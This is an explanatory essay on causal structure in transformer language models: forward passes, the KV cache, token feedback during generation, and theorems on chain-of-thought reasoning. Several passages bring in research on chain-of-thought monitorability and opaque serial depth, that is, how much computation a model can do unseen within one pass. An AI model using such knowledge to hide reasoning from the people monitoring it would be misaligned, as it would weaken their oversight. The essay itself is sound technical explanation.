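# Feedback and Cyclic Causation in Language Models

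## Tokens, layers and causal graphs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers from bottom to top. To write a paragraph, a program runs the network, picks a piece of text according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The output of each run therefore becomes part of the next run's input, although nothing flows backwards within a run. Engineers call it feedback when a system's output goes on to influence that system. Whether a language model has feedback, and where, depends partly on its architecture and partly on what counts as a causal loop.

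### From a sentence to the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that vocabularies generally range from 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Rare words often split into several tokens, but in the sentence "Fido is a dog", an example from *information flow in transformers* by the blogger nostalgebraist, each word can count as one. Every token has a position in the sequence, with "Fido" at position 1, "is" at 2, "a" at 3 and "dog" at 4.

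Suppose the input so far is "Fido is a". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer then updates the vector at each position. The vector that the model holds for one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks arrive at their outputs, also call it the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made central to their analysis. Layers add to this vector and do not overwrite it. Write h(t, ℓ) for the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ. The update, in the form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, is then

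h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention(t, ℓ) + feed-forward(t, ℓ).

The feed-forward part works on each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. A typical model repeats both operations in each of its 10 to 100 layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Attention works through several units per layer, called heads, that run side by side. From the hidden state entering the layer, a head computes a query, a key and a value for each position, all of them vectors. At position 3 it compares the query for "a" with the keys for "Fido", "is" and "a", turns the three matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the three values in those proportions. In general the output of a head at position t is

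o(t) = Σ α(t, j) v(j), summed over all positions j ≤ t,

where v(j) is the value at position j and the weights α come from applying the softmax function (which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers adding up to one) to the products q(t)·k(j)/√d, with d the length of a key. The condition j ≤ t is the left-to-right mask. Almost any noun could follow the word "a" on its own. What makes "dog" likely is the name two positions earlier, and attention can bring that information forward to position 3. Nothing at position 3 can reach back to "Fido".

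Attention is also restricted to keys and values from its own layer, a rule nostalgebraist dwells on because it looks wasteful. Attention in layer 5 at the word "a" uses the keys and values that layer 5 computed for "Fido" and cannot use those from layer 90, even when they already exist. Together with the mask, this rule prevents cycles within a single run of the network.

After the top layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. It then applies softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens through all the layers to this probability distribution. Given "Fido is a", the model might put most of the probability on "dog" and some on "good".

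A forward pass produces a distribution over the next word, and a separate sampling step chooses the word, often by a random draw. If the draw gives "dog", the program appends "dog" to the sequence and runs another pass to get the distribution for position 5. This is autoregressive generation, and one complete continuation of a prompt is a rollout. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(Fido) × P(is | Fido) × P(a | Fido is) × P(dog | Fido is a). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this product for sequences in general.

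The second pass would repeat most of the work of the first. Because of the mask, the new token "dog" cannot change the hidden states at positions 1 to 3, so recomputing them would give the same results. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the sum above needs only the newest query, but the keys and values of every position. Programs therefore store the keys and values from each layer in a KV cache. In the usual setup, described in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), a prefilling phase processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, and a decoding phase then adds one new key and value per head and layer for each generated token.

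*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needs 0.33 MB of cache for every token, or about 3.3 GB for a text of 10,000 tokens. In the standard design, the cache holds only what the program would otherwise compute again from the text. Discarding it after each token would slow the program down but, apart from rounding differences, would not change the output.

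### Causal models and interventions

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. A directed path follows arrows head to tail, and a directed cycle is a directed path that ends where it began. A graph with no directed cycle is acyclic. In a causal graph, the points are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. Aspirin and headaches make a small example, one that Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, also use (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph). Let A be the number of tablets a patient takes and H the severity of the headache an hour later, with these invented equations:

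A = U
H = 8 − 3A

Here U is the number of tablets the patient happens to reach for. U is exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the model, while the model determines A and H. If U = 1, the patient takes one tablet and H is 5.

An intervention replaces one of the equations, usually with a fixed value. Setting A to 2, written do(A = 2), deletes A = U and leaves the equation for H unchanged, so H becomes 2. Setting H to 0 with, say, a stronger drug leaves A at 1. The arrow from A to H represents this difference, which a correlation between tablets and headaches could not reveal. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an exact test for an arrow. Y is a direct cause of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value given by the equation for X.

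A forward pass already consists of equations of this kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), with the input X as the only exogenous variable and everything after it deterministic. In McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the same treatment covers a full transformer: the input tokens are exogenous, and the equations of the layers determine the hidden states, the outputs of attention and feed-forward parts, and the final scores. Nobody has to infer this causal model from data, since it is the program that runs. (McGrath and colleagues add that they are not claiming the network has itself learned a causal model of the world, which would be a quite different thing.)

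In the running example, a researcher can intervene on such a model by patching. She runs the network on "Felix is a" and saves the hidden state at position 1 after layer 10. She then runs it on "Fido is a", replaces the hidden state at the same place with the saved one, and lets later computations proceed as usual. If the probability shifts from "dog" towards "cat", the hidden state at that place carries information that matters for the choice. Other interventions set a single neuron to zero or replace the computation of a group of units with a different function.

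Researchers can routinely set one variable in a network to an exact value while holding the others fixed, and can run the same input again. A doctor cannot set a headache to exactly 5 while holding the rest of the patient fixed, or run the same morning twice. Geiger and colleagues contrast deep learning models with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and change every small variable of a network with complete precision. McGrath and colleagues call their situation almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis, because they know the causal model down to each parameter and can read all of its variables at once.

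Individual parameters have no obvious meaning, and it remains unclear which units an analysis should use. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers, though they thought these too coarse. The effects of an exact intervention can also be hard to interpret. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, expecting the score of the model's preferred token to fall. Often a later attention layer then contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where they made up for about 70% of the drop in score. The change in the final score alone would therefore understate the replaced layer's contribution.

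### What "loop" can mean

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater, which changes the temperature. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) gives an example in which the heater can come on when the temperature is below 19 degrees and go off when it is above 21. The room cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time with the heater off and warms by 0.5 with it on. If the heater switches as soon as it can, a room that starts at 20 degrees cools to 19 in about 10 units of time, then warms to 21 in 4 units and cools back to 19 in 20, repeating this cycle every 24 units.

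People would call this a loop, and they could mean different things by it. They could mean the wiring diagram, where one line runs from the temperature sensor to the heater and another from the heater back to the room. The diagram forms a closed path even when the heater is unplugged. Or they could mean that the process repeats every 24 units of time. But a process can repeat without feedback. A heater on a timer also goes on and off at regular intervals, even though the room's temperature doesn't affect it.

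Or they could mean that the temperature is among its own causes. Whether that is true depends on what "the temperature" refers to. Suppose each moment has its own variables, T(t) for the temperature and S(t) for the state of the heater. Then T(t+1) equals T(t) + 0.5 if the heater is on at time t, and T(t) − 0.1 if it is off. S(t) depends on both T(t) and S(t−1), because the heater keeps its previous state between 19 and 21 degrees. If the heater is forced on at time 5, when the room is at 19.5 degrees, the temperature at time 6 becomes 20.0 instead of 19.4, but the temperature at time 5 does not change. Each temperature influences later temperatures through the heater, but not itself.

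The unrolled graph has a separate copy of each variable for every time step, and for the thermostat it is acyclic. Merging all the T(t) into one variable and all the S(t) into another gives the collapsed graph. This graph has a directed cycle, because one arrow runs from temperature to heater and another runs back, even though the physical system has not changed.

Reisach and colleagues reason that, because causes precede their effects, two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them covers more than one point in time. Headaches lead people to take aspirin, and aspirin relieves headaches, but a headache at one o'clock cannot cause someone to take a tablet at noon. *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (2021) points out that such cycles therefore involve no influence travelling back in time.

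A cyclic graph can reflect limits in the data rather than carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics in Causal Inference* discusses price and demand, each of which affects the other. Time indices remove this cycle too, but economists who have only figures collected over a whole period may be unable to separate the steps, and would then use a cyclic graph.

Time indices also help only if every trip round the loop takes at least one time step. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) has both cases in one model of how materials fail. Damage reduces stress and stress drives damage. In the material's internal state, each loop passes through an earlier time step. Across the whole loaded body, however, damage, stress and strain must reach equilibrium within the same step. Predicting the effect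 of an intervention there requires solving the equations jointly, and such models need their own mathematics. The cycle exists relative to the model's variables, even if the equilibrium really takes a moment to reach and the time step is too coarse to show it.

A paper may describe an effect as feedback even when the causal graph has no cycle. McGrath and colleagues, for example, describe a "negative-feedback" effect in which late feed-forward layers lower the score of the preferred token. These layers counteract what earlier layers wrote, but they change nothing in the earlier layers, and every arrow between them runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

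In a diagram of a language model writing text, an arrow runs from the chosen token back to the input, forming a loop. The process also repeats for every token. These facts don't show whether any variable in the model is among its own causes or only among the causes of later variables. In which of these senses does a language model contain feedback?

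## Why a single forward pass contains no cycle

Within a single forward pass, no variable is among its own causes. We can prove this from the layer numbers. As before, h(t, ℓ) is the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, and h(t, 0) is the vector that the model looks up for the token at position t. Layer ℓ computes h(t, ℓ) from only the states h(j, ℓ−1) at positions j = 1, …, t, so every arrow into h(t, ℓ) starts exactly one layer lower. A path of k arrows therefore ends k layers above its starting point and can never return to it.

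A more detailed graph would have separate points for the queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs inside each layer. Numbering these points in the order the layer computes them extends the proof to that graph.

The proof does not use the left-to-right mask. Some transformers have no mask, because they process complete sentences and don't have to predict what comes next. In such a model, "Fido" can influence "a" and "a" can influence "Fido", but only at successive layers. For example, h(1, 1) feeds into h(3, 2), which feeds into h(1, 3). The mask adds a second ordering, by position, because no arrow then leads to an earlier position.

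### Many paths, all equally long

In a 3-layer model reading the four tokens of "Fido is a dog", a path from the first token's embedding, h(1, 0), to the last token's top state, h(4, 3), has three arrows, one per layer. Its positions after layers 1 and 2 determine the whole path.

| Position after layer 1 | Possible positions after layer 2 | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 |
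| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

That makes 10 paths. On one of them, information from "Fido" moves to position 4 in the first layer and stays there. On another, it stays at position 1 until the third layer, where it moves to position 4. All 10 paths have three layer steps.

With n tokens and L layers, a path is a sequence of L − 1 intermediate positions that never decreases. There are C(n + L − 2, L − 1) such paths, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The example has C(5, 2) = 10. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 paths in the three-layer model and more than 10⁵⁷ in a model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3. These counts are a poor measure of how much any one path matters, because a tiny attention weight at one step nearly eliminates that path's effect.

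A longer text adds paths but doesn't make any of them longer. Serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computations that must happen one after another, is L layers whether the text has 4 tokens or 4,000.

The serial depth of a forward pass, counted in elementary operations, grows slightly with the number of tokens, T. Attention adds up contributions from all positions, and adding T numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, takes about log₂ T rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, allowing each operation at most two inputs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T. At the model's maximum text length, this is 4,490, less than 3% above the bound for a single token.

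*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) approximates the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer as L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. With d = 4,000, this gives 65 operations per layer for a text of one token and 95 for a text of a billion tokens. By the paper's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

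### What a lower layer cannot read

Suppose the model works out at layer 60 that "Fido" is a dog's name. Attention reads only from its own layer, so layers 1 to 60 at the later token "is" cannot use this result. Layer 61 is the first that can, and by then most of the computation for that token may be over. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) was an early objection to this restriction.

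*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with the word "bank". It draws on an experiment by Lepori and colleagues with Gemma 2 9B, in which the hidden state for "bank" mixed the financial and river meanings in the lower layers and settled on the river meaning only deep in the network. If the meaning settles at layer 6, layers 1 to 5 cannot use it when processing any later word. The paper also shows a 2025 dialogue in which Fred takes a day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, but when it was then asked about an ATM, it called one "highly likely".

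The dialogue is weaker evidence than the experiment. Mozer and colleagues note that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models are much less prone to the error. The model's first reply also contained the words "river bank", so by the second question even the lowest layers had the right meaning available in the text. The restriction may make such mistakes more likely, but it doesn't fully explain this one.

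The restriction matters more when a model has to keep updating something, such as the position of a robot that goes forward, turns left or turns right on a small grid. The robot's position after each move depends on its position before. If the model holds the old position at layer 3, the updated position can appear at layer 4 at the earliest, and the one after that at layer 5. A model that works this way runs out of layers if the walk is long enough. Fan and colleagues trained a standard transformer on walks of 100 actions, and it reached 68% accuracy. A variant whose lower layers could read the higher layers' earlier results reached 100%.

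However, a model does not have to follow the moves one by one. The robot's final direction depends only on how many left and right turns it has made, and attention can total these at once. Its position is harder to compute, because a step forward at the edge of the grid has a different effect from a step in the middle. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that about log n layers are enough for a large class of such problems with n inputs. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

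A second test by Fan and colleagues suggests that training is part of the difficulty. They gave models short programs of 100 statements to execute. With three variables, the standard transformer scored 33.7% with 4 layers and 47.4% with 8. With five variables, its score fell from 37.5% with 4 layers to 29.1% with 8, which should not have happened if a shortage of layers were the whole problem. The variant scored 99.1% with three variables and 92.6% with five.

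Letting lower layers read those stored results would not create a cycle, because the new arrows would still lead from earlier positions to later ones. Some architectures allow this. MBaert points out in the blog post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) that models which run their layers repeatedly can do it by sharing cached keys and values between depths. Standard transformers don't allow it, because the restriction makes training fast.

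### Two orders, one computation

The 3-layer model has twelve hidden states for "Fido is a dog", and a program can compute them in different orders. It can finish all three layers for "Fido", then all three for "is", and so on, which takes twelve stages. Or it can compute layer 1 for all four tokens at once, then layer 2, then layer 3, which takes three stages. In both orders, everything a state depends on is available before that state is computed. Both orders use the same equations and inputs, so they give the same results.

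The second order requires the whole text in advance. During generation, the program cannot start on position 4 until it has chosen the token there. The text already exists during training, so the model can process every position together and compare each prediction with the actual next token, such as "is" after "Fido" and "a" after "Fido is". A 96-layer model can then process a 1,000-token text in 96 successive stages instead of 96,000.

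*information flow in transformers* explains that the apparently wasteful rule about layers lets the positions run side by side. If layer 1 at "is" could read the top layer's result at "Fido", it would have to wait for that result. Recurrent neural networks, the older design for text, do have to wait. Training one requires looping over the positions and, at each position, over the layers, while training a transformer requires looping only over the layers. nostalgebraist thinks this difference probably accounts for most, or even all, of the advantage that transformers have over recurrent networks.

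A transformer processes all positions in parallel during training but generates tokens one at a time. Training would be of little use if these two modes gave different results. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, a blog post that describes itself as very speculative, points out that an attention or feed-forward unit at a given position receives the same inputs in either mode, so it produces the same output. The post concludes that if transformers have experiences, both modes must produce the same ones. That conclusion also assumes that experience depends only on what each component computes, not on the timing.

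In practice the equality is approximate, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without the cache in three open models, using 600 maths problems per model. No tokens changed with 32-bit numbers, but about 1% changed with the less precise 16-bit format.

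In the paper's headline result, from its main 16-bit test, the two methods gave different text in all 31,500 comparisons. But the average difference between the two probability distributions was around 100 times as large as in the smaller 16-bit test. Rounding alone seems unlikely to explain both figures, and the two programs in the main test may have differed in some other way. The 32-bit result is what the equations predict.

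### Features that look like loops

The residual connection adds a layer's update to the old hidden state and passes the result forward, though the way it is written and drawn suggests something feeding into itself. Programmers often write it as x = x + f(x), where the x on the right is the hidden state before the layer's update and the x on the left is the state after it. Diagrams show it as a curved line that leaves the main path and joins it again, but this line only carries the old state forward.

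Attention to earlier positions is confusing for a different reason. When the word "a" attends to the earlier word "Fido", the state at "Fido" influences the state at "a". The causal arrow therefore runs from "Fido" to "a", even though people draw the attention arrow from "a" back to "Fido". The query at "a" helps determine how much of the value at "Fido" enters the sum, but it doesn't change that value.

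The model also uses the same weights at every position. Layer 5 multiplies the state for "Fido" and the state for "a" by the same matrices, so a diagram with one box for layer 5 shows that box being used repeatedly. Sharing weights does not by itself make the state at one position affect the state at another. Each shared weight is a common cause of many states, since a researcher who edits it changes the computation at every position. But the weights are constant during a forward pass, so no state affects them and reusing them does not create a cycle.

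### What the KV cache adds

The text and the weights determine the contents of the KV cache, so it is not a separate memory, even though it persists from one forward pass to the next and users never see it. Each key and value is a hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, k = W_K h and v = W_V h in the notation of *InfoFlow KV*. Many models rescale the hidden state before this multiplication and rotate the key afterward by an angle that depends on its position. The hidden states are themselves computed from the text and the weights.

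Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed the keys and values from the hidden states entering each layer and compared them with the cached ones. In five models the difference was exactly zero. They also had each model write 30 tokens about why the sky is blue, always choosing the most probable token, once with the cache and once reprocessing the whole text at every step. Both runs gave the same 30 tokens in all six models, though the run without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

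The sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, was an exception in the first test. Twenty-nine of its 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the recomputed keys did not match in those layers. When Qasim and colleagues ran the model with recomputed keys and values throughout, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing. Their method had ignored the special way those layers handle positions. The failure is not evidence that the cache holds extra information, because the model wrote identical text when it processed everything from scratch in the normal way.

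The experiments included no models above 4 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units. The algebra does not depend on model size, though. One further test adds little to the algebra. Qasim and colleagues replaced the hidden states for a question about the language of France with those for a question about Australia's capital, and the model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. It could not have answered otherwise, because every input to the remaining layers came from the second question.

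Their practical proposal is more doubtful. They suggest storing one hidden state per token instead of the keys and values, which in Gemma 3 4B would take 5 KB rather than 136 KB, and they say that this one vector is enough for all layers. But in their own equations, each layer has a different hidden state. To compute the state entering layer 20 from a lower one, a program has to rerun the layers in between, for the earlier positions as well. Storing the states for all 34 layers would avoid that, but would take 170 KB per token, more than the keys and values take.

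So the cache contains no information that couldn't be computed from the text. But later positions receive keys and values from every layer, which can contain results the model computed but never output, such as its interpretation of "bank". Similarly, someone who knows two large numbers can in principle work out their product, but still benefits from being given it.

Cached values are also causes. If a researcher changes one value for "Fido" at layer 10 and leaves the text alone, the prediction after "a" may change. Recomputing the cache from the text would undo the edit. The redundancy result assumes that nobody has interfered. It explains where the values come from and does not rule out their having large effects on what comes next.

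A language model's architecture could allow it to report on its own earlier processing, because later positions can access the intermediate results of earlier ones directly and along a vast number of paths. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use those paths for this purpose.

The routes are limited. In Gemma 3 4B, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers, but the values that one layer passes on from it have only 1,024, so a layer cannot pass on a full copy. Results from higher layers also arrive with fewer layers left to process them. The top state at each position has no arrow to any later state, so it influences the rest of the text only through the token that the program chooses from the probabilities computed from it.

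## How generated tokens feed back into the model

When the program draws "dog" after "Fido is a", a result from the top of the network gets back to the bottom, because the vector for "dog" is the input to layer 1 at position 4. With L for the number of layers, p(3) for the probabilities after "a" and x(4) for the chosen token, the route is

h(3, L) → p(3) → x(4) → h(4, 0).

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) calls this the token feedback channel. If layer 90 computes that Fido is probably a dog, layer 1 can use that result at the next position only to the extent that it affected which token was chosen.

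### The graph of a whole rollout

Token feedback leads from layer L back to layer 0, so layer numbers alone no longer rule out a cycle. Ordering the points of the unrolled graph first by position, then from bottom to top within each position, rules out a cycle. In this order, each token comes just before its own vector, and the probabilities come just after the top layer.

| Arrow | Position | Height |
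|---|---|---|
| h(j, ℓ−1) → h(t, ℓ), with j ≤ t | same or later | up |
| h(t, L) → p(t) | same | up |
| p(t) → x(t+1) | later | down |
| x(t+1) → h(t+1, 0) | same | up |

Every arrow leads either to a later position or upward within the same position, so no path can return to its starting point, however long the rollout.

This proof needs the left-to-right mask, unlike the proof for a single pass. Without the mask, adding "dog" would change the hidden states at positions 1 to 3, so the graph would need a new copy of those states for each pass. That graph would still have no cycle, because its points could be ordered by pass and then by layer.

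Generation lengthens the longest path through the computation. Each generated token can add another pass through all L layers, so m generated tokens allow a chain of m × L layer steps. For a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, that is 96,000 successive steps, which training avoids.

A model can use a long path only if the tokens it writes carry results back to the bottom layer. If it writes a row of dots before its answer, whatever the question, it runs many extra passes, but the dots carry no results back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use this to explain an earlier experiment in which models prompted to write only dots did no better than models that answered at once.

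### What fits through a token

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so spelling one out would take almost 4,000 tokens. The 65,536-bit figure measures storage, not how much of the content the model could use.

When a model generates the word "dog", the word itself doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 95%, or that "good" was the second most likely word. Tirosh and colleagues argue that models therefore have to recompute some results and drop continuations they might have kept open.

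The two numbers overstate the loss, however, because attention at position 4 can still read the lower states at position 3, including h(3, L−1), which is only one layer below the top. But only layer L can read that state, and there is no later layer to build on it.

Tirosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues which suggests that this delay can lead to wrong answers. The experiment used questions that need two steps, such as finding a book's author and then the author's mother. Sometimes the model found the first answer too late in the network for the remaining layers to find the second. Moving the hidden state from that later layer to an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures.

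### Sampling noise

The draw that picks a token needs its own variable in the causal model. Let u(t) be a random number between 0 and 1, and give each token a stretch of that interval as long as its probability. If "dog" has the stretch from 0 to 0.6 and "good" the stretch from 0.6 to 0.7, then u(3) = 0.35 gives "dog" and u(3) = 0.65 gives "good". The equation for the token is

x(t+1) = choose(p(t), u(t)).

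Like the number of tablets that the patient happens to reach for, u(t) is exogenous. No arrow leads into it, so it cannot create a cycle. Once all the random numbers are given, the prompt determines the whole rollout, apart from rounding. Changing u(3) alone can change every later token but no earlier one. (A bad draw stays in the text too, where it can contribute to repetition and growing errors.)

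Noise also uses some of the route's capacity. If the model gives two words a probability of 50% each, the choice between them contains one bit of information, which comes from the random number rather than the hidden state.

Programs can avoid sampling noise by always choosing the most probable token. An observer who has the earlier text and the weights then learns nothing new from that token, because they could have computed it themselves. The token still helps the model by making a result from the top layer available to the bottom layer. The 16.6 bits limit how many different results one token can distinguish, but they are a poor guide to how useful any of those results is.

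### Reading a text and writing one

When a model reads an existing text, the text supplies the tokens. The model still computes probabilities after "Fido is a", but they don't affect the word at position 4, so the causal graph has no arrow from p(3) to x(4). Reading therefore amounts to intervening on every token at once.

Suppose a model writes "Fido is a dog" and is later given the same sentence to read. Apart from rounding, the hidden states are the same both times, but changing one can have different effects. If a researcher had changed the top state at position 3 while the model was writing, the next word might have been "good". If she changes that state while the model is reading, the next word in the sentence is still "dog".

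A prompt therefore gets only L layer steps of processing before the model starts to write. Each text in ordinary training also gets only L layer steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that training doesn't send gradients, the signals that show how to adjust each weight, back through the choice of a token to the pass that produced it. Models have to learn what to write in other ways, such as by imitating texts that contain worked steps or by reinforcement learning, which rewards rollouts that reach a right answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reinforcement learning improves the written reasoning indirectly, through its contribution to the answer.

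### A serial task with and without written steps

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A model can find the parity of 101101 by writing the running parity after each bit.

| Step | Last written parity | Next bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
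| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each step the model fetches two bits and writes 1 if they differ. A longer string needs more passes but no more layers.

A model that has to answer immediately can count the 1s instead, as with the robot's turns. Attention that weights all six positions equally gives the average of the bits, 4/6, from which later layers can recover the count and check whether it is even. With a million bits, though, changing the count by one changes the average by only a millionth. Li and colleagues prove that if numerical precision stays fixed as the string grows, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail once the string is long enough. A fixed number of layers is enough if the precision can grow with the logarithm of the length, and in their experiments one layer sufficed.

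Tracking shuffled cups is harder. Five different cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The order of the instructions matters, so counting doesn't help. A model that writes steps can write the new arrangement after each instruction. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes less than 7 bits, and a single token can hold everything the next step needs from the previous one.

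Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to give the final arrangement without written steps. Even after 40,000 training steps, the models solved only lists of up to 6 instructions and did no better than chance on lists of 12 or more. Mathematicians call this task composition in the group S₅. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

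A large model may reach this limit only on very long lists, because the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, according to a proof that Mozer and colleagues cite.

### What the theorems establish

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. Several theorems compare what transformers can compute with and without one, using classes of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but limits each gate to two inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The limit on shuffling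 cups depends on this conjecture.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) uses this conjecture to show a limit on how well transformers can evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime number. The result applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. For any fixed number of layers, and any limit on the width that is a power of the input length, there is an input length at which no such transformer can always give the right answer directly. The proof translates logical formulas into arithmetic, with 1 for true, 0 for false, and a × b for "a and b". A transformer that could do the arithmetic could therefore also evaluate logical formulas, a problem that TC⁰ doesn't contain if the conjecture is true.

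A transformer of constant size can do the arithmetic if it writes out the steps, according to the summary of Feng and colleagues' study in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024). But the models that Feng and colleagues trained on expressions with up to 15 numbers could handle only up to 18. Here too, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

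In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) ask how many steps are needed. Their answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| proportional to n | every task that a machine with finitely many states can do, such as parity or the cups |
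| any power of n | exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows come from a construction that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, adds that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps they write.

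This construction shows why feeding back one token at a time can be enough to keep track of the tape. Each new token only has to record the latest change, because the transcript as a whole contains the tape and attention can reach any part of it.

The construction also needs some idealised parts. Attention must divide its weight equally among the best matches and give nothing to the rest, and a position must not attend to itself. Each layer must be able to rescale a selected part of the hidden state. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The upper limits in the table need only the last of these four conditions.

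Li and colleagues prove a similar result with numbers of constant precision, which is closer to real hardware. Their transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. At each step, attention retrieves the gate's two inputs and the feed-forward part calculates its output, which the model writes as the next token. That token is fed back into the bottom of the network, so the number of layers doesn't limit the depth of the circuit. A weakness of the result is that the position vectors contain the circuit's wiring, so each input length can have its own set of weights, whereas a real model uses one set for all lengths.

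Li and colleagues also explain why a few steps add little. With log₂ n steps that each write a 0 or a 1, only n different chains are possible. A shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one whose steps are consistent, so it doesn't need to compute the steps in sequence.

### Written steps in trained models

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that had learned step-by-step tasks, including parity. They found attention heads that fetch the next input for each step, which they named iteration heads. In the parity example, the last written parity is already at the current position, so an iteration head only has to find the next bit before the feed-forward part combines the two. Training can therefore produce the method in the table of parities, at least in small models on simple tasks, though large models may use a less tidy method.

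Worked steps could also help simply because they give the model more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to produce the correct intermediate answers at the input positions without receiving them back as input. On the cups task, only the models that received the written steps as input did well, which is good evidence that the feedback itself matters. Models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five cups.

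Li and colleagues gave the models the correct steps and checked whether they predicted every one, rather than letting them write freely. If a model that always takes its most probable token predicts every step correctly, it would have written the same steps itself.

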